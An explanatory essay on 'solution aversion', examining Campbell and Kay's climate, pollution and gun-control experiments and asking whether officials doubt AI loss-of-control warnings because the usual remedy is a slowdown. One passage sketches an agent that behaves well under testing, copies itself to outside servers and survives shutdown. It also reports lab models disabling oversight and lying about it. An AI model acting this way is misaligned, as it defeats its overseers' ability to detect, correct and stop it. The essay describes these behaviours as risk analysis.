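# Solution aversion and disbelief in AI risks whose remedies threaten industry

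## What solution aversion means and why it is applied to AI risk

Solution aversion is the tendency to doubt that a problem is real or serious because one dislikes the remedy linked to it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein illustrated it with a medical example in a column published in the Bangor Daily News. A doctor tells a patient that a serious illness requires a year of gruelling treatment, and the patient questions the diagnosis and wants a second opinion. If the doctor had prescribed a pill instead, the patient might have taken it without question, even though the illness and the grounds for diagnosing it would have been the same.

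Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay of Duke University's business school named the tendency in *Solution Aversion* (2014), which reported experiments on climate change, air pollution and violent home break-ins. Earlier accounts of climate scepticism had already treated it as a case of motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. The usual example is a smoker who finds reasons to distrust the research on tobacco. People mostly cannot believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that looks reasonable to them. So they examine unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence, and stop looking once they have found a flaw. Campbell and Kay proposed a different source for the motive. On their account, the climate sceptic dislikes what governments propose to do about warming, and need not have any special feeling about warming itself.

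Solution aversion means doubting a problem because one dislikes its remedy. Someone who doubts a problem and also dislikes its remedy does not necessarily show solution aversion, since the doubt may rest on the evidence and the dislike on something else. The term applies only if the same person, given the same evidence and a more welcome remedy, would have doubted the problem less. In Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, Campbell noted that a proposed solution should not, logically, affect belief in the problem. Kay predicted that the more a remedy threatens someone, the more likely that person is to deny the problem. An observer who knows how much a remedy threatens each group should therefore be able to guess which group will deny the problem.

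People also deny dangers because the danger itself frightens them, which is motivated reasoning but not solution aversion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that talk of human extinction reminds people of their own deaths, and that people defend themselves by playing the warning down. When the researchers tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents, existential risk was the least effective theme at mobilizing people. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences of opinion about AI risk, records six speakers who say that researchers and institutions are complacent or in denial because the risks are unsettling. Such fear should, if anything, make people welcome an effective remedy. Pride can also lead people to deny a danger without any aversion to the solution. In an interview quoted in PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential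 risk*, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio explained his own late conversion by saying "I didn't want to think too much about it", because it was hard to accept that decades of his work might be dangerous. His explanation does not involve regulation.

### Belief, priority and policy support

Solution aversion is a claim about belief in the problem, meaning how likely or severe someone thinks a harm is. That belief is distinct from the priority the person gives the harm and from their support for any particular policy.

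A farmer thinking about global warming could hold any one of these without the other two. He might be nearly certain that dangerous warming is coming, yet care more about the closure of the local hospital and oppose every climate bill because he expects other countries' emissions to outweigh the cuts. Or he might think severe warming unlikely but worry about it most because the worst case would ruin him, and still oppose the bills because of other countries' emissions. Or he might doubt the science, rarely think about it, and vote for wind subsidies because he would earn rent from a turbine on his land.

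Opinion surveys suggest that many people support action on a problem they don't think is doing harm yet. A Pew poll of 3,524 American adults in March 2026, reported in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), found that only a fifth of Republicans and right-leaning respondents thought climate change was harming people, yet 31% of Republicans wanted more federal climate policy. So at least roughly one in ten must want more policy without thinking climate change is already harming people, though some of them may expect it to later.

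Even Campbell has used the term loosely. Writing in Scientific American's *Why Some People Resist Advice on How to Behave in the Pandemic*, he described solution aversion as a tendency to "resist or deny the problem". His examples ranged from lonely extroverts to young people who kept partying because staying home seemed uncool. Some of them may well have convinced themselves there was no danger, but others surely believed in the virus and went out anyway. The definition above covers only people who deny the problem, not those who accept it but resist the advice.

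Sunstein's example of the patient raises the same difficulty. Taking a pill is easy, so a patient who thinks the diagnosis only moderately likely has good reason to take it, and equally good reason to want more tests before starting a treatment that takes up a year. Both reactions are compatible with the same degree of belief. To find out whether the proposed treatment affects that belief, a researcher would have to ask how likely the patient thinks the illness is when each treatment is proposed, and compare the answers.

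People can also be concerned about AI risks without thinking them likely or ranking them above other problems. Trippenbach and colleagues, drawing on several surveys, report that around 60% of people say they are concerned about AI escaping human control. People in the same countries rate catastrophic outcomes as unlikely and rank AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, yet broadly favour strong regulation. These views are consistent with one another. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an Associated Press poll in which about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That question measures importance, so a respondent who put the chance of losing control at one in a hundred could still give that answer.

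The same caution applies even more strongly to officials, because they leave a record of votes, speeches and budgets but seldom state how likely they think a risk is. A minister's vote against a bill to slow AI development shows opposition to the bill, but it is weak evidence about whether the minister thinks the danger is real.

### Two risks and the remedies people attach to them

Warnings about AI describe several dangers, and two of them matter here because people usually attach such different remedies to them.

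Misuse is the risk that people use AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. Suppose a man with little laboratory training wants to release a virus. A chatbot explains the procedure and works out why his first attempts failed, and he orders the genetic material from a company that makes DNA on request. AI can already do parts of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Experts still disagree about how much such help would benefit a novice, who must also obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures.

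According to the same review, synthetic DNA is probably the most straightforward route to a modified pathogen, so a narrow remedy is possible: DNA companies can screen orders and refuse the dangerous ones. Screening is a targeted control, meaning a remedy aimed at one dangerous use or user that allows general development to continue. An AI company could lose nothing from screening and keep training larger models.

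Loss of control is the risk that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. For example, a company might set an AI agent to work on its own research and give it access to a lot of cloud computing. Training has left the agent with a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended, perhaps because they rewarded it for convincing its graders when they wanted it to be right. The agent can tell when it is being tested and behaves well then. In ordinary operation, it copies itself to outside servers, and when engineers notice something wrong and shut it down, the copies keep running.

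Researchers have seen parts of this scenario in laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that, when told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. It also describes a model that copied to new servers what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves). For the full scenario to occur, a system must have the required capabilities, a propensity to use them against its overseers, and a setting that gives it the access to do damage. Some experts think an outcome as bad as human extinction is plausible, while others think catastrophe is implausible because they expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Because experts disagree, an official's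 doubt about the risk is not by itself a sign of bias.

The remedy most often proposed with this warning is to slow AI development. Slowing measures delay, cap or halt frontier development, meaning the leading companies' work on the most capable AI models. They include waiting periods before a company may train or release a stronger model, licences, limits on computing power, and an outright moratorium. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked in an open letter whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and called on laboratories to pause their largest experiments, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recounts. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By October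 of that year even leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump resisted out of concern that China would gain an advantage. As stated, his objection is to the remedy and doesn't show what he thinks of the danger.

Public debate habitually pairs loss of control with a slowdown, but it doesn't have to. Researchers who worry about loss of control also work on monitoring what models write as they reason, looking inside models for signs of trouble, and limiting what an AI system has permission to do. A company can adopt all of these without pausing anything. Misuse sometimes prompts calls for broader restrictions, such as limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Whether remedies for loss of control cost the industry more than remedies for misuse is therefore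 a separate factual question. But solution aversion depends on the remedy an official thinks of on hearing the warning, and for loss of control that is very often a slowdown.

Solution aversion looks applicable to AI because the same technology and companies give rise to two warnings, one about misuse and one about loss of control, and only the second seems to threaten the industry's main business. If officials readily accept the first warning but doubt the second, solution aversion could explain the difference.

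Solution aversion is not the only explanation. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computing dean at the university, said that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. Yet the public does not seem especially averse to slowing AI. In the Associated Press poll, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reports a poll in which Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. These are separate surveys with different questions, so the inference is rough. Still, if people who would like a slowdown also worry more about misuse, something besides dislike of the remedy must explain at least part of that difference in worry, such as a human villain being easier to picture.

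### The question and four answers to it

Do officials discount warnings that AI may escape human control because the best-known remedy is to slow frontier development? Would they find the danger more believable if the same evidence came with a milder remedy?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests the second question for AI, whether on officials or on anyone else. Any answer has to combine inference from other fields, such as climate and crime, with what governments have said and done about AI. Four answers are worth examining.

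One explanation is that the proposed remedy causes the disbelief. Officials want the growth, or the lead over China, that they expect from frontier development, so they have a motive to find a danger far-fetched if addressing it would require giving some of that up. If this is right, more evidence will persuade them less than those presenting it hope, and proposing a different remedy may work better.

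Another explanation is that officials lack information, or have seen nothing yet that would alarm them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, gives some support to the first half of this. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight", the use of AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, 15% agreed that people can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with the term. This is a correlation among specialists, and people already worried about AI may have read more about it. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 of them backed its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation. Those lawmakers signed up even though they heard about an unwelcome remedy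 along with the danger. However, their signatures record support for a campaign and don't show what each of them believed before the briefing.

A remedy can also be a fair reason for doubt. An official who asks for stronger proof before accepting a slowdown may not be biased, just as a patient may reasonably want a second opinion before a year of treatment. A careful listener will also give a warning somewhat less weight if the people who issue it already wanted the remedy.

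The last answer is that loss-of-control warnings help the industry. Talk of uncontrollable machines advertises how powerful the product is, and it may draw attention away from harms that AI is doing now. It may also lead to regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage, if only the largest firms can afford to follow the resulting rules. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, rejects the charge of hype, pointing out that many of the people giving warnings are scientists with nothing to gain and that the companies said almost nothing about such risks until May 2023. If the charge is right, the first answer is wrong about whose interests the remedy threatens. The remedy would burden the leading companies' smaller rivals, and an official who dismisses the warnings would be resisting the industry rather than protecting it.

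## The climate and crime experiments of Campbell and Kay

The suggestion that officials disbelieve a warning because they dislike its remedy goes back to four studies that Campbell and Kay published in 2014 in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Three dealt with the environment and one with crime. The researchers recruited members of the American public online, fewer than 200 for each study, and the result that journalists quoted most often depends on the answers of 40 Republicans.

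### Party, scepticism and the cost of climate policy

Study 1 was a survey of 189 people, with no experimental treatment. Republicans were more sceptical about climate change than Democrats, as in most polls. Campbell and Kay suspected this was because Republicans expected climate policy to damage the economy.

Campbell and Kay checked this with a mediation analysis, a statistical method for testing whether a third variable accounts for some of the link between two others. Suppose that on a seven-point scale of belief in climate change, Democrats average six and Republicans four. The analyst then compares Democrats and Republicans who expect the same amount of economic harm from climate policy. If the gap between them is one point, beliefs about economic harm statistically account for half of the original two-point gap. These numbers are invented, but in the real data, beliefs about economic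 harm also accounted for some of the difference between the parties.

Campbell and Kay traced denial of climate change to "fear of the specific solutions associated with that problem" (quoted in HuffPost, 2014). Their finding competed with another explanation of the partisan divide, that conservatives and liberals differ in how much climate change itself frightens them.

Study 1 can't establish this, because the influence could run the other way. A man who has decided that global warming is a hoax will think that a carbon tax would hurt the economy for no benefit. His scepticism came first, yet a mediation analysis would count his answers as evidence for solution aversion. Or he may have picked up both opinions from the same radio host, in which case neither caused the other. Surveys of this kind often have this problem, and Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) acknowledged it in their own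 data on climate belief and support for carbon pricing. To find out whether a remedy changes belief, researchers have to control which remedy people hear about.

### The climate experiment

In Study 2, Campbell and Kay gave 81 Democrats and 40 Republicans the same statement about climate science but varied the proposed remedy. According to the statement, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, expected temperatures to rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1.8 degrees Celsius) in the 21st century and held humans responsible for changes in the climate. Some participants also read a recommendation that the United States restrict emissions. The others read that the country could fight climate change, and profit, by leading the world in green technology.

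According to VICE News, the researchers then asked how much temperatures would rise, whether humans were contributing to climate change, and whether humans could fix it.

These experiments have an advantage over a survey because the participants did not choose what to read. A Republican who distrusted climate scientists was about as likely to read about emission limits as about green technology, so the two groups should have started with similar opinions. If their answers differed by more than chance would produce, the text about the remedy must have caused the difference.

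Among Republicans who read about emission limits, 22% said temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement had predicted, compared with 55% of those who read about green technology. Democrats' answers did not differ significantly between the two remedies.

Many Republicans appear to have judged the forecast partly by what it would oblige the country to do. The other 78% of the emission-limits group didn't necessarily deny climate change, because the percentage shows only how many people met a threshold. A Republican who expected three degrees of warming fell short of it, and so did one who expected none. Some of the shift may have come from people who lowered their estimates a little without denying that the problem exists.

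### Why two pairs of figures are in circulation

Press accounts of this experiment give different numbers. Duke Today and VICE News gave 22% and 55%. In *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (Bangor Daily News, 2014), Sunstein gave 17% and 64% and described them as the shares of Republicans who agreed with the IPCC.

Both pairs of percentages come from the paper, but they measure different things. The 22% and 55% are the shares who accepted the warming estimate. The 17% and 64% come from a combined measure of belief that also includes whether humans can fix the problem. Sunstein's description was therefore imprecise. The statement participants read attributed to the IPCC a forecast and a claim about human responsibility, but nothing about whether the problem could be solved.

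Press accounts give percentages without group sizes, but the sizes can be inferred. The 40 Republicans fell into two groups, and only splits of 18 and 22 or 9 and 31 allow 22% of one group and 55% of the other, after rounding. The second split is impossible because no whole number of people out of 9 rounds to 17%. That leaves 18 who read about emission limits and 22 who read about green technology. This inference relies on rounded percentages and assumes that every Republican answered every question.

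| What the figure measures | Emission limits | Green technology | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the warming estimate | 4 of 18 (22%) | 12 of 22 (55%) | 32 points | about 4 to 61 |
| Combined belief, including that humans can fix the problem | 3 of 18 (17%) | 14 of 22 (64%) | 47 points | about 21 to 73 |

In the green-technology group, 14 Republicans qualified as believers on the combined measure, but only 12 accepted the warming estimate. So at least two counted as believers while expecting less warming than the statement predicted.

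The 22% and 55% are the better figures for judging whether a remedy affects belief in the problem, even though the gap between them is smaller. Whether humans can fix climate change is largely a question about the remedy. A Republican might think that American emission limits are futile because other countries will go on burning coal, but have great faith in American engineers. Asked whether humans can fix the problem, he may well say no after reading about limits and yes after reading about technology, without changing his view of the danger. The 47-point gap includes people like him, so it probably overstates how much the remedy changed belief that the problem is real.

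### How much 40 Republicans can establish

The gap in agreement with the warming estimate is 32 percentage points, but with so few people, chance alone could have made it much larger or smaller than the true effect. The standard error, the usual measure of this uncertainty, is the square root of (0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 18) + (0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 22), or about 14 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 4 points to about 61. The choice of remedy could therefore have almost no effect on Republicans' beliefs or a very large one.

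The finding is fragile, because the interval would have included zero if five Republicans in the emission-limits group had accepted the estimate instead of four. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better than the formula above, gives a probability of about 5.4% that chance would produce a result as lopsided as the one observed if the remedy made no difference. That is just above the customary cutoff of 5%. This doesn't overturn the finding, since Campbell and Kay had each person's answers and could run finer tests than a reader can with four percentages.

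The 32-point gap is reasonable evidence that the remedy made some difference, but the size of the gap is especially doubtful. With groups of 18 and 22 people, a difference must reach roughly 30 points to pass the usual test of significance. If the remedy really shifted Republican belief by 20 points, which would still be a remarkable effect for a few sentences of text, an experiment of this size would detect the effect only about one time in four, and the measured gap would then be around 30 points or more. Because journals prefer significant results, striking figures from small experiments tend to shrink when somebody repeats the work with more people.

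Little of this appeared in the coverage. Sunstein told readers of the Bangor Daily News that the experiment had "a large number of participants" and was powerful evidence about the motives of climate sceptics. Campbell and Kay were more careful, and Duke Today, the university's news service, reported their view that studies with larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture.

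Sunstein reported that about 80% of Democrats agreed whichever remedy they read about, and concluded that the remedy made no difference to them. If the 81 Democrats were split evenly between the remedies, the margin of error on that comparison is about 17 points in either direction. The data are compatible with no effect, but also with a modest one that the experiment was too small to detect. With agreement already so high, a more attractive remedy also could not have raised it much.

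### Aversion, attraction and cost

Even if one takes the shift among Republicans at face value, aversion may not have caused it. The groups of 18 and 22 account for all 40 Republicans, so apparently every one of them read the warming forecast with a remedy attached. Without a comparison group that saw no remedy, one can't tell whether emission limits lowered belief or green technology raised it.

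If 50% of Republicans would have accepted the forecast with no remedy attached, then the emission limits caused nearly all of the difference, which is solution aversion as Campbell and Kay defined it. If only 25% would have accepted it, then the emission limits changed almost nothing. These Republicans were already sceptical, and the prospect of profit made them more willing to believe, which would be a kind of wishful thinking. *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025), a later paper on which issues people consider important, does distinguish solution aversion from solution attraction.

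If disliked remedies suppress belief in a problem, a warning about loss of control of AI should become more credible once people stop hearing it alongside proposals for a slowdown. If attractive remedies raise belief, leaving out the slowdown would achieve little by itself, and the people giving the warning would have to offer a remedy that officials wanted.

The two remedies also differed in more than one respect. Emission limits involve government restrictions and impose costs, while green technology, as the researchers described it, involves private enterprise and earns money. Republicans may have objected to the government's role, which is the ideological explanation, or they may have preferred the remedy that made money. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would also need to test a cheap regulation and an expensive market remedy, for example. Democrats presumably like money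 as much as Republicans do, and the promise of profit made no detectable difference to them, which gives some support to the ideological explanation. But most Democrats were already convinced, so it could hardly have made a large difference.

Campbell told VICE News that the green-technology remedy was still a way of protecting the environment, which Democrats care about, and that most Democrats accept some free-market ideas. By his explanation, neither remedy threatened them, so solution aversion would not have changed their answers.

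That seems fair as an account of this experiment, but it creates a difficulty for the theory. If researchers judge whether a remedy threatened a group by whether the group's beliefs shifted, no result could count against the theory. The theory makes a real prediction only if researchers establish beforehand who dislikes the remedy. Study 2 used party membership as a rough guide to that, and in the remaining two experiments Campbell and Kay examined the relevant attitudes directly.

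### Air pollution and belief in the free market

In Study 3, 120 Republicans considered strong claims from the American Lung Association, a health charity, about the damage that air pollution does to the lungs. The claims came with a policy response that either did or did not fit a commitment to free markets. As in the climate experiment, the researchers kept the problem the same and changed the remedy, but this time they also took account of how strongly each person believed in the free market.

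The strong believers in free markets were more willing to accept the Lung Association's claims when the remedy fit their principles. Republicans with weaker free-market convictions didn't show this effect.

Campbell and Kay used only Republicans in Study 3 to separate ideology from party loyalty. In Study 2, a Republican who read about emission limits might have seen them as something Democrats want and rejected both the problem and the remedy out of party loyalty, regardless of his views about government and markets. Study 3 makes this less likely. If party loyalty explained the reaction, we would expect Republicans in general to react against regulation, whatever they thought about markets. Campbell summed up the finding for VICE News by saying "It's about ideology not about party membership."

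His summary is somewhat stronger than the evidence. Researchers cannot randomly assign free-market beliefs, and Republicans who hold them strongly probably differ from other Republicans in other ways. For instance, they may follow politics more closely and so be quicker to recognize a policy as one the other party favours, while less attentive Republicans may not know their party's position on an issue such as lung disease. If so, party loyalty could still explain why the effect appeared where it did.

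Sample size is a problem again. To see whether a remedy affects strong believers more than weak ones, a researcher must estimate its effect in each group and compare the two. If 120 people divide evenly by strength of belief and by remedy, each of the four groups has 30 members, and the difference between the two effects has twice the standard error of the remedy's estimated effect on the whole sample. The pattern in Study 3 fits the theory, but the estimate is less precise than a sample of 120 might suggest.

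Study 3 suggests that the effect extends beyond climate change, where decades of partisan argument have taught people which answers their side gives. Air pollution had attracted less partisan argument, but it still brings environmental regulation to mind, and conservatives had strong opinions about that long before the study. People's ideologies don't yet include such a settled view on slowing AI development. Officials may resist slowing it to protect economic growth or military advantage, whereas Campbell's own account centres on ideology. Kay's broader prediction, that people deny problems whose remedies threaten them, would cover such officials, but none of the four studies tested threats to a person's job or budget or to a country's position against its rivals.

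### Gun control and home intruders

Campbell and Kay designed Study 4 to show that solution aversion is not limited to conservatives, because the first three studies could suggest that it is. The study concerned violence by home intruders and was the largest of the three experiments, with 188 participants, according to Duke Today. Participants read an article that argued either for or against gun control, and then rated how serious the problem of intruder violence was. The researchers grouped them by their views on gun control.

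Supporters of gun control rated the problem of violent break-ins lower after reading the article against gun control, which implied that the remedy was to loosen gun laws, something they disliked. According to Duke Today, they were more likely to play down how often violent break-ins happen. That is a question of fact, so the result concerns belief in the problem. Sunstein described the same people as expressing less concern, which could refer to the priority they gave the problem as well as their belief in it.

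The same pattern appeared among supporters of gun control, who are mostly liberal, when the remedy was one that liberals dislike. This strengthens the theory, because if only conservatives had shown the pattern, something about conservatives could have explained it, such as a general distrust of scientists.

Supporters of gun rights, however, showed no significant shift. Campbell's explanation for the Democrats in Study 2, that the green-technology remedy didn't threaten them, doesn't work here. Gun control does threaten people who care about gun rights, so the theory predicts that they should have played down intruder violence after reading the article in favour of it. The sample may have been too small to reveal the change. Some supporters may also have had an opposing motive to think the danger serious, because protection against intruders is one of the main reasons people give for keeping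 a gun. If so, predicting who will deny a problem requires knowing what else the problem means to people, as well as how much the remedy threatens them.

Study 4 also has a weakness that Study 2 mostly avoids. In the climate experiment, both groups received the same forecast of 3.2 degrees alongside the remedy. In the crime experiment, the remedy came inside an article that argued for it, and such an argument is hard to make without describing intruders. A writer who opposes gun control may describe a homeowner who faces an armed burglar with nothing to defend himself, while a writer who favours it may dwell on how easily the burglar got his weapon. One account may make break-ins seem more frequent or more deadly than the other does. Differences in the ratings could then come from how severe each article made the problem sound, regardless of how readers felt about the remedy.

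If the articles differed only in severity, supporters of gun rights should have changed their views in the same direction as everyone else, but they didn't change them significantly. Severity is probably not the whole explanation, but it could be part of it, especially if these supporters already had firm ideas about intruders and paid less attention to how the articles described them.

Readers could also dispute the articles' claims. According to Sunstein, in one article gun control would reduce intruder violence, and in the other it would increase it. Someone convinced that guns make homes more dangerous will think the second claim false, and may then judge the writer unreliable and doubt the rest of the article, including its account of how common the violence is. A reader's rating of the problem can't by itself show whether that doubt is bias or ordinary good sense, which depends on whether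 a remedy can be a fair reason for doubt.

### What participants meant by their answers

All three experiments measured what people said just after reading a short text. Some participants may have said less or more than they believed. A Republican who has just read a proposal to restrict emissions, and is then asked how much the planet will warm, may give a low number to express opposition to the proposal. He might reason quite differently about sea level if he were buying a house on the Florida coast the following week. Psychologists have no simple way to distinguish such answers from sincere beliefs, although paying people for accurate answers sometimes helps when there is a fact to check. That wouldn't work for predictions of warming over the rest of the century, because the participants wouldn't live long enough to be paid.

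The same doubt arises over officials, who have stronger reasons than anonymous participants to say what suits their policy. An official who calls a danger far-fetched in a speech may believe that it is, or may be defending a decision already made for other reasons. If Campbell and Kay mainly found that participants were willing to give convenient answers, we could learn something from their work about what officials say, but little about what they think.

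The experiments also do not show how long the effect lasts. Participants encountered one remedy on one occasion, whereas someone in government who works on AI for a year will hear about licences, evaluations, export controls and a moratorium, along with objections to each. Repeated exposure might strengthen a first reaction against the warning, or it might weaken the connection between the danger and any single remedy, so that dislike of a moratorium no longer affected belief in the danger.

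### What the authors and their readers made of the findings

In Physics Today's *Journalists examine the “solution aversion” response to climate science* (2014), Campbell said that solution aversion "puts a label and framework around a concept" that earlier work on motivated reasoning had already suggested. He saw the contribution as bringing that work together and testing it under controlled conditions on several issues. Campbell and Kay call the idea novel more than once in their paper, but add near the end that it complements much previous theory and research.

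Solution aversion follows naturally from well-supported theory, so it needs less evidence than an idea that comes out of nowhere. Psychologists have observed motivated reasoning in many settings, and it would be odd if it never involved remedies. The results of specific experiments are less certain. Other psychologists had already tried presenting environmental protection in terms that suited people attached to the existing order, and when researchers repeated one such experiment, they reported *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*. Brookfield's (2016) thesis, *Motivated disbelief in immigration policy*, applied Campbell and Kay's design to immigration and found the predicted shift on only one of two measures in its first study. We can be fairly confident that people sometimes doubt problems because of their remedies, but not that any particular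 change of wording will make them believe.

Campbell told HuffPost that conservatives could not see themselves taking part in the usual story about climate change, and that climate communicators were partly to blame. He suggested talking about innovation or about protecting America. But he also warned that ideologies are central to people's sense of who they are and don't change easily, so anyone in climate communication was "playing a long game." That warning is a little hard to reconcile with an experiment in which a single passage seemed to more than double Republican agreement, but easier to reconcile with the smaller effects that the data also allow.

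HuffPost's account of the study pointed out how the tendency could sustain itself. Conservative politicians who doubt that the climate is changing have no reason to propose remedies, so the remedies on offer all come from the other side, and conservatives go on disliking them. If this happens outside the laboratory, the disliked remedies are partly a result of the disbelief as well as a cause of it. An experimenter who hands people a remedy they like better skips the hard step of getting someone on their own side to propose one.

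Physics Today reports that Chris Mooney of the Washington Post thought the study helped explain why people argue about climate science, but cautioned against assuming that praise for green technology as a free-market solution would reduce the political divide. Participants in the experiment heard about one remedy, and no one contradicted it. In an actual debate, conservatives who hear about profitable green technology will also hear about carbon taxes, often from the same people, and may suspect that agreeing to the first will lead to the second.

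Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people respond to science, raised a broader version of this concern. He called the work "a very solid piece of research", but told VICE News that researchers now had to leave the laboratory and find out which effects they could reproduce in the real world. He saw promise in Palm Beach County, Florida, where the Board of Commissioners was at first sceptical about adapting to climate change. Local advocates avoided the national argument and talked about how often residents' streets flooded, and the commissioners agreed to move the roads that flooded most. Unlike the four studies, this case involved people with the power to act. But the advocates had changed the subject as well as the way they presented the remedy, and a commissioner could vote to move a flooded road without becoming more convinced of climate change.

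## The case that slowing AI development makes loss-of-control warnings harder to accept

Suppose officials resemble the Republicans in the climate experiment, who accepted a warming forecast less often when it came with emission limits than when it came with green technology. The argument about AI then runs as follows:

1. People discount problems whose remedies they dislike.
2. They associate loss of control with slowing measures, and misuse with targeted controls.
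3. Many officials see slowing measures as a threat to economic growth, to investment or to their country's position in the race with China.
4. Those officials therefore discount loss of control more than they discount misuse, and by more than the evidence warrants.

This argument is an inference from research on climate and crime, and nobody appears to have published it in full. The closest statement is in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a computer scientist's survey of the reasons people give for dismissing the danger. Yampolskiy argues that people whose careers and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe, and fear that any concession could lead to a "slowdown in progress or a moratorium on development", or even a ban.

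Yampolskiy's argument covers much of this case, but it is about researchers and companies, not officials, and treats the fear of a moratorium as one part of a general conflict of interest. Refusing to concede a danger also doesn't prove disbelief in it. A laboratory director who privately believes in the danger but keeps quiet to avoid regulation is being strategic, not showing solution aversion. One of Yampolskiy's anecdotes has the same ambiguity. After a paper on deliberately malicious AI appeared, senior researchers contacted the people who wrote it, worried about how it might affect funding for AI research. They disliked the consequences of the warning, but they may well have believed it. The danger in that case was also closer to misuse than to loss of control, so warnings of either kind can make people fear for the field's future.

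Other writers draw on the climate debate more loosely. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, blames what went wrong over climate on motivated reasoning and confirmation bias, "combined with social rewards". On that account, people believe what their friends approve of, which could happen whatever the remedy was.

### What each step needs

The claim that people discount problems whose remedies they dislike has to hold for officials, who have staff and months of briefings, as well as for members of the public who read one short text. It also has to hold for the reasons officials would have to dislike slowing AI development. Campbell and Kay's participants seem to have objected to remedies on ideological grounds, which may matter little for AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and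 found that left-right ideology made no difference to support for regulating AI. If solution aversion affects officials' beliefs about AI, the reason is probably what they stand to lose, which none of the 2014 experiments tested.

If officials associate loss of control with a slowdown, that can affect their judgment even if less burdensome remedies are available. But the association is weaker than the argument implies. According to Brookings, two months after the open letter of March 2023 called for a pause, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't propose a pause, so officials who encountered the danger there had no remedy to dislike unless they thought of the earlier letter. Pollsters sometimes remove the association altogether. One question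 in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) describes mandatory guardrails that would prevent both bioweapons and AI "evading human control", so respondents consider the same remedy for both dangers.

The argument also requires officials to dislike slowing measures for a reason that would remain if they were convinced of the danger, such as a data centre under construction in a senator's home state or a defence plan that assumes a lead over China. Otherwise, their disbelief may be causing the dislike, as it may have in Campbell and Kay's survey. Survey data on AI leave the direction of causation open too. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used American data from 2023 and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it or banning some of it. Solution aversion would produce that correlation, but so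 would people wanting action on dangers they believe in.

The conclusion that officials discount loss of control more than the evidence warrants is the hardest part to establish. Suppose a fair reading of the evidence put the chance of a serious AI-assisted biological attack over the next decade at 10%, and the chance of a serious loss of control at 4%. An official who gave those figures would be right to take misuse more seriously, but one who said 10% and 1% would be discounting loss of control. These numbers are invented, and experts disagree too much about loss of control for us to replace them with an agreed fair reading. We therefore can't infer solution aversion from a minister talking more about bioweapons than about runaway AI.

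### The merchants of doubt

Dislike of regulation has previously shaped what educated people said about scientific evidence. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway studied a handful of American physicists, none of them climate scientists, who disputed the evidence on one environmental harm after another. Oreskes explains in the podcast interview *Weaponizing Uncertainty* that these physicists had become prominent through Cold War work on weapons and rocketry, and had advised governments. She and Conway first became suspicious when they noticed that four physicists who attacked climate science had also attacked the science on tobacco.

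Money was part of the motive. One of the four, Frederick Seitz, had run a research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. But Oreskes and Conway argue that the deeper motive was a belief in free markets, hardened by decades of opposing communism. These men saw environmental regulation as a step towards government control of everything. Another of them, Fred Singer, objected to the remedy in a report on whether second-hand smoke does harm. He warned that unless someone set careful limits on the government's role in regulating dangers, there would be no limit to its control over people's lives.

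The best evidence for this reading is the range of subjects. Second-hand smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming involve different sciences and industries, but all four led to calls for regulation. A physicist with an honest technical objection to climate models has no particular reason to doubt that smoke harms the lungs. This argument resembles the logic of Campbell and Kay's experiments, but it lacks random assignment, and the historians had to infer motives from letters and publications.

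It is weaker evidence about belief. Someone can fear regulation and attack the science that supports it while knowing that the science is sound. If the physicists did that, they opposed the remedy without deceiving themselves about the problem.

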